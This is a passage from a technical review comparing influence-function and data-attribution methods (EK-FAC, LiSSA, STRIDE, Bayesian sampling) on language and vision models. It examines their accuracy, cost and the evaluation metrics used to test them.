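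The experiments also provide little evidence about how well an accurate inverse would work. On Mistral, LiSSA's accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the dot product's on every task, which suggests that it hardly corrected for curvature. DataInf can strongly suppress at most one steep direction per layer. Both are weak approximations, so their poor results don't show whether EK-FAC or ASTRA would have done better.

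The second reason is uncertain convergence. During fine-tuning, the accuracy of DataInf and the gradient dot product rose and fell together, while comparing representations remained reliable. Unstable gradients could explain this, since DataInf and the dot product use the same gradients. A better inverse would not remove that instability.

The third reason is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 91 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved them the same distance but changed the rate by only 0.24 points. This is a good argument against measuring influence by distance, but influence scores also depend on direction, so two movements of the same length can have very different scores.

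### Removing a property from the training data

Li and colleagues assumed that the influential examples were those of the same class as the query. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this kind of assumption by retraining. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without sentences that had a particular property, and kept only the queries that the model trained on all the data got right and the other got wrong. They then checked whether influence scores for the model trained on all the data ranked the removed sentences highly. Their largest model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

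The experiments covered four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts. One phenomenon was negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. Removing sentences with these words cut the largest model's accuracy on them from 86% to 54%, so the model had learned from those sentences. Removing the text that supported the facts lowered accuracy on them by less than four percentage points, probably because other text still supported the answers.

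Each query came in a correct and an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two versions. The best results for each phenomenon varied widely:

- For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training sentences had the property.
- For questions and negative polarity items, up to 51% did.
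- For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did.
- For facts, at most 35% did.

K-FAC was the best of the three gradient methods on all four grammatical phenomena. TrackStar was best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. Curvature therefore helped here, but Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC to compressed gradients and scaled them to length 1, so the results do not carry over directly to K-FAC with full gradients.

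They left out EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction because it did not clearly improve their results. That seems to conflict with the digit experiments, where K-FAC's eigenvalues caused 18 to 46% of the LDS loss. Compression may explain the difference, since random projection evens out the eigenvalues and leaves less to correct.

A sentence without the chosen property can still be influential. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Low precision may therefore partly reflect a narrow definition of relevant text. Other results look more like errors. For facts, 22% of K-FAC's top sentences on Wikipedia were fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to length 1, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

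### Predicting retraining without gradients

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, compared attribution methods on pretrained language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using the LDS. Their own method avoids parameter gradients and the inverse Hessian altogether:

1. It assigns each training example to several random subsets of the data.
2. For each subset, it learns a small correction to the model's output that improves predictions on that subset and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged. The correction uses the model's internal activations, and the model's own weights stay fixed.
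3. For a query, it applies each correction and records the change in loss.
4. It looks for a small set of example scores whose sums over the subsets reproduce those changes.

The last step assumes that few training examples matter for each query. On the largest model, STRIDE typically gave a nonzero score to 56 of about 11.4 million training examples.

The table gives the LDS over 500 queries and the running time for the largest model. GTE is a general model for comparing the meaning of texts, and AirRep is a text-comparison model trained to predict influence.

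| Method | 286 million | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | – | 116.1 |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |

STRIDE had the highest LDS at every size and was about five times as fast as LoGra. But all the scores were low, and LoGra scored only slightly higher than methods that don't use the trained model. The comparison doesn't include EK-FAC or ASTRA, so it provides little evidence about how much a better inverse would help.

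Some of these figures may be unreliable. Neither LoGra nor AirRep could finish on the largest model, so Dagli and colleagues estimated their running times from partial runs, yet they report an LDS for LoGra on that model. The LDS required retraining 256 models, each on about 30% of the data. At the largest size, this would take about 8,000 GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations per second, or 11 months on one GPU, which is hard to reconcile with the single H100 they report using. STRIDE may also have an advantage on the LDS because its training objective rewards effects that add up across examples, as the LDS assumes they do.

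### Sampling instead of inverting

The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues is more closely related to the original formula. It describes how the average of f over a distribution of parameters would change if one training example had more weight.

Let θ* be the trained parameters. The probability density is proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ wᵢL(zᵢ,θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²),

where every weight wᵢ is 1 to begin with and γ keeps the samples near θ*. The derivation has three steps:

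1. The average of f is the integral of f times this exponential, divided by the integral of the exponential alone.
2. Differentiating the first integral with respect to the weight of z contributes −E[f·L(z,θ)]. Differentiating the second contributes E[f]·E[L(z,θ)].
3. Their sum is −Cov(f, L(z,θ)), the negative covariance.

If f and the loss on z tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, giving z more weight lowers f. The identity is exact and involves no second derivatives.

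The sampling-based score reduces to damped influence when the loss is quadratic and both f and L(z,θ) are linear. The parameters then follow a normal distribution with the damped inverse Hessian as its covariance matrix. In the three-direction example, after suitable scaling, the samples have variances of 0.01, 0.91 and 9.09 along the eigenvectors. If both gradients are (1,1,1), the covariance of f and L(z,θ) is the sum of these variances, 10.01, which equals the magnitude of the exact damped score. Flat directions contribute most here because the samples spread furthest along them.

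To draw samples, Kreer and colleagues repeatedly take a small gradient step on a random batch, pull the parameters back towards θ* and add random noise. After each draw, they compute the loss of every query and training example. With enough draws, they can estimate the covariances directly from these losses. Unlike EK-FAC, the method works for any type of layer, but a sampler that explores the distribution poorly will still give the wrong covariances.

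On CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters, the method's LDS was similar to EK-FAC's, slightly higher when scoring covered a small part of the training set and slightly lower when it covered more. EK-FAC was about five times as fast. The scores varied substantially between repetitions of the whole experiment. The paper's LDS formula, as printed, ranks queries within each retrained model rather than retrained models for each query, so the values are not comparable with those of other studies.

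The Bayesian method did much worse on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Its LDS was 0.110, the best value from a wide search over sampler settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the gradient dot product. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampler and expect better samplers to close the gap, but have not yet shown this.

The settings also imply very strong damping. To first order, the damping λ equals γ divided by the weight the sampler gives to the average training loss. That makes λ about 50 in the CIFAR-10 experiment and 62.5 for Pythia-14M. EK-FAC used damping of 10⁻⁸ on CIFAR-10, so the two methods estimated quite different quantities.

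### The cost on a model with 2.8 billion parameters

Kreer and colleagues report that sampling was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models they tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC's fitted matrices for the 2.8-billion-parameter model also took up 41 GiB on disk, while the sampler saved only its final results.

This benchmark strongly favours sampling because it scored only 400 training sequences against 18 queries but fitted EK-FAC on a million sequences. If a gradient counts as three forward passes, the 2,000 draws take about as much arithmetic as one million forward passes, and fitting EK-FAC takes about as much as six million. The rest of the hundredfold difference must come from other sources, such as computing eigenvectors and the memory-saving options in the EK-FAC software. Fitting EK-FAC on 100,000 documents,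 as Ruis and colleagues did, would take less arithmetic than the sampling.

Sampling takes a lot of computation when there are many training examples to score. It needs 2,000 forward passes per example, about 670 times as much arithmetic as the single gradient EK-FAC needs. Sampling is better suited to detailed comparisons within a small set of texts, because one run gives the influence of every training token on every query token, which EK-FAC software does not compute efficiently. In samples from Pythia-2.8B, the strongest influences were often between words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle".

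Neither method's top-ranked sequences made obvious sense when Kreer and colleagues scored a whole answer from this model. In their ICLR 2026 presentation, they list the choice of sampler settings as an open question and put the method's current scale at about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

### What each test measures

The studies above disagree partly because they measure accuracy against different references. The table lists the four most common tests and one way each can give a misleadingly good result.

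| Test | Reference | How a poor inverse can still do well |
|---|---|---|
| PBRF correlation | A model optimised to stay near the current one | The reference stops as early as the solver |
| LDS | Models retrained on random subsets | Averaging scores over several models hides random errors |
| Finding mislabelled data | Labels that researchers changed | Wrong labels often produce large gradients |
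| Retrieval | Text of the same class or with the same fact | Similar text often has similar gradients |

Correlation with the PBRF is the most direct test of the inverse, and EK-FAC did about as well on it as LiSSA. This test cannot identify the best damping, because each value of λ defines a different PBRF. The LDS can be used to choose λ because it compares predictions with the results of retraining, which do not depend on λ. A change in damping can therefore raise the LDS while leaving the correlation with the matching PBRF unchanged.

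The LDS and retrieval give the most weight to different training examples. Suppose effects add up exactly, and let sᵢ be the predicted score of example i and tᵢ its true effect. Over random subsets of a fixed size, the covariance between the summed predictions and the summed effects is proportional to Σᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄), where s̄ and t̄ are the averages. The correlation across subsets therefore equals the correlation between s and t across all training examples. The LDS uses rank correlation, which usually gives a similar value.

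Suppose ten of 10,000 training examples have a true effect of 10, and the rest have effects of 1 or −1 at random. One method scores those ten perfectly but assigns the other scores at random. Another scores those ten as zero and gets all the others right.

| Method | Share of the true top ten found | Correlation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top ten correct | 100% | 0.09 |
| Everything else correct | 0% | 0.95 |

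The first method is more useful for finding the source of one answer, and the second for predicting what happens after removing half the data.

Searches for mislabelled data usually test only self-influence. Suppose the exact inverse has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and an approximation replaces it with the identity. For the gradients (1,0) and (0,1), both matrices give self-influences of magnitude 1. The influence between the two examples has magnitude 0.9 under the exact inverse and zero under the approximation. If each gradient belonged to a different layer, this error would come from ignoring interactions between layers, and testing only self-influence would not detect it.

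A method can score well on retrieval tests by recognising text instead of estimating its effect on the model. Dagli and colleagues inserted copies of test problems into the data used to fine-tune a language model, then searched for each copy. AirRep found 90% of the copies whose answers the model had memorised and 94% of the copies whose answers it had not, so it evidently detected matching text whether or not the model had learned from it.

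A small change to a retrieval test can alter how the methods rank. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, the keyword search BM25 was worse than the influence methods at finding facts when all of them ranked sentences by the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the difference in BM25's scores depends only on the country names, and sentences that mention just France rank as highly as those that mention both Paris and France. BM25 did much better with the correct answer alone. But for reflexive pronouns, the influence methods needed the incorrect version to find the right sentences.

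Influence scores are also commonly used to choose training data, and a method's results there do not closely follow its LDS either. Dagli and colleagues used each method to select 1,000 of 100,000 instruction-following examples for each of 66 tasks, then fine-tuned a small model on the selection. The table compares each method's LDS on the same dataset with the resulting F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers.

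| Method | LDS | F1 after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 43.0 |
| TF-IDF | 0.025 | 49.5 |
| LoGra | 0.133 | 49.9 |
| STRIDE | 0.193 | 49.7 |
| AirRep | 0.211 | 49.7 |

TF-IDF scores hardly predict the effects of retraining, but selecting data with them worked almost as well as using the other methods. Examples with similar wording probably come from the same kind of task, which seems to be enough for selecting data here.
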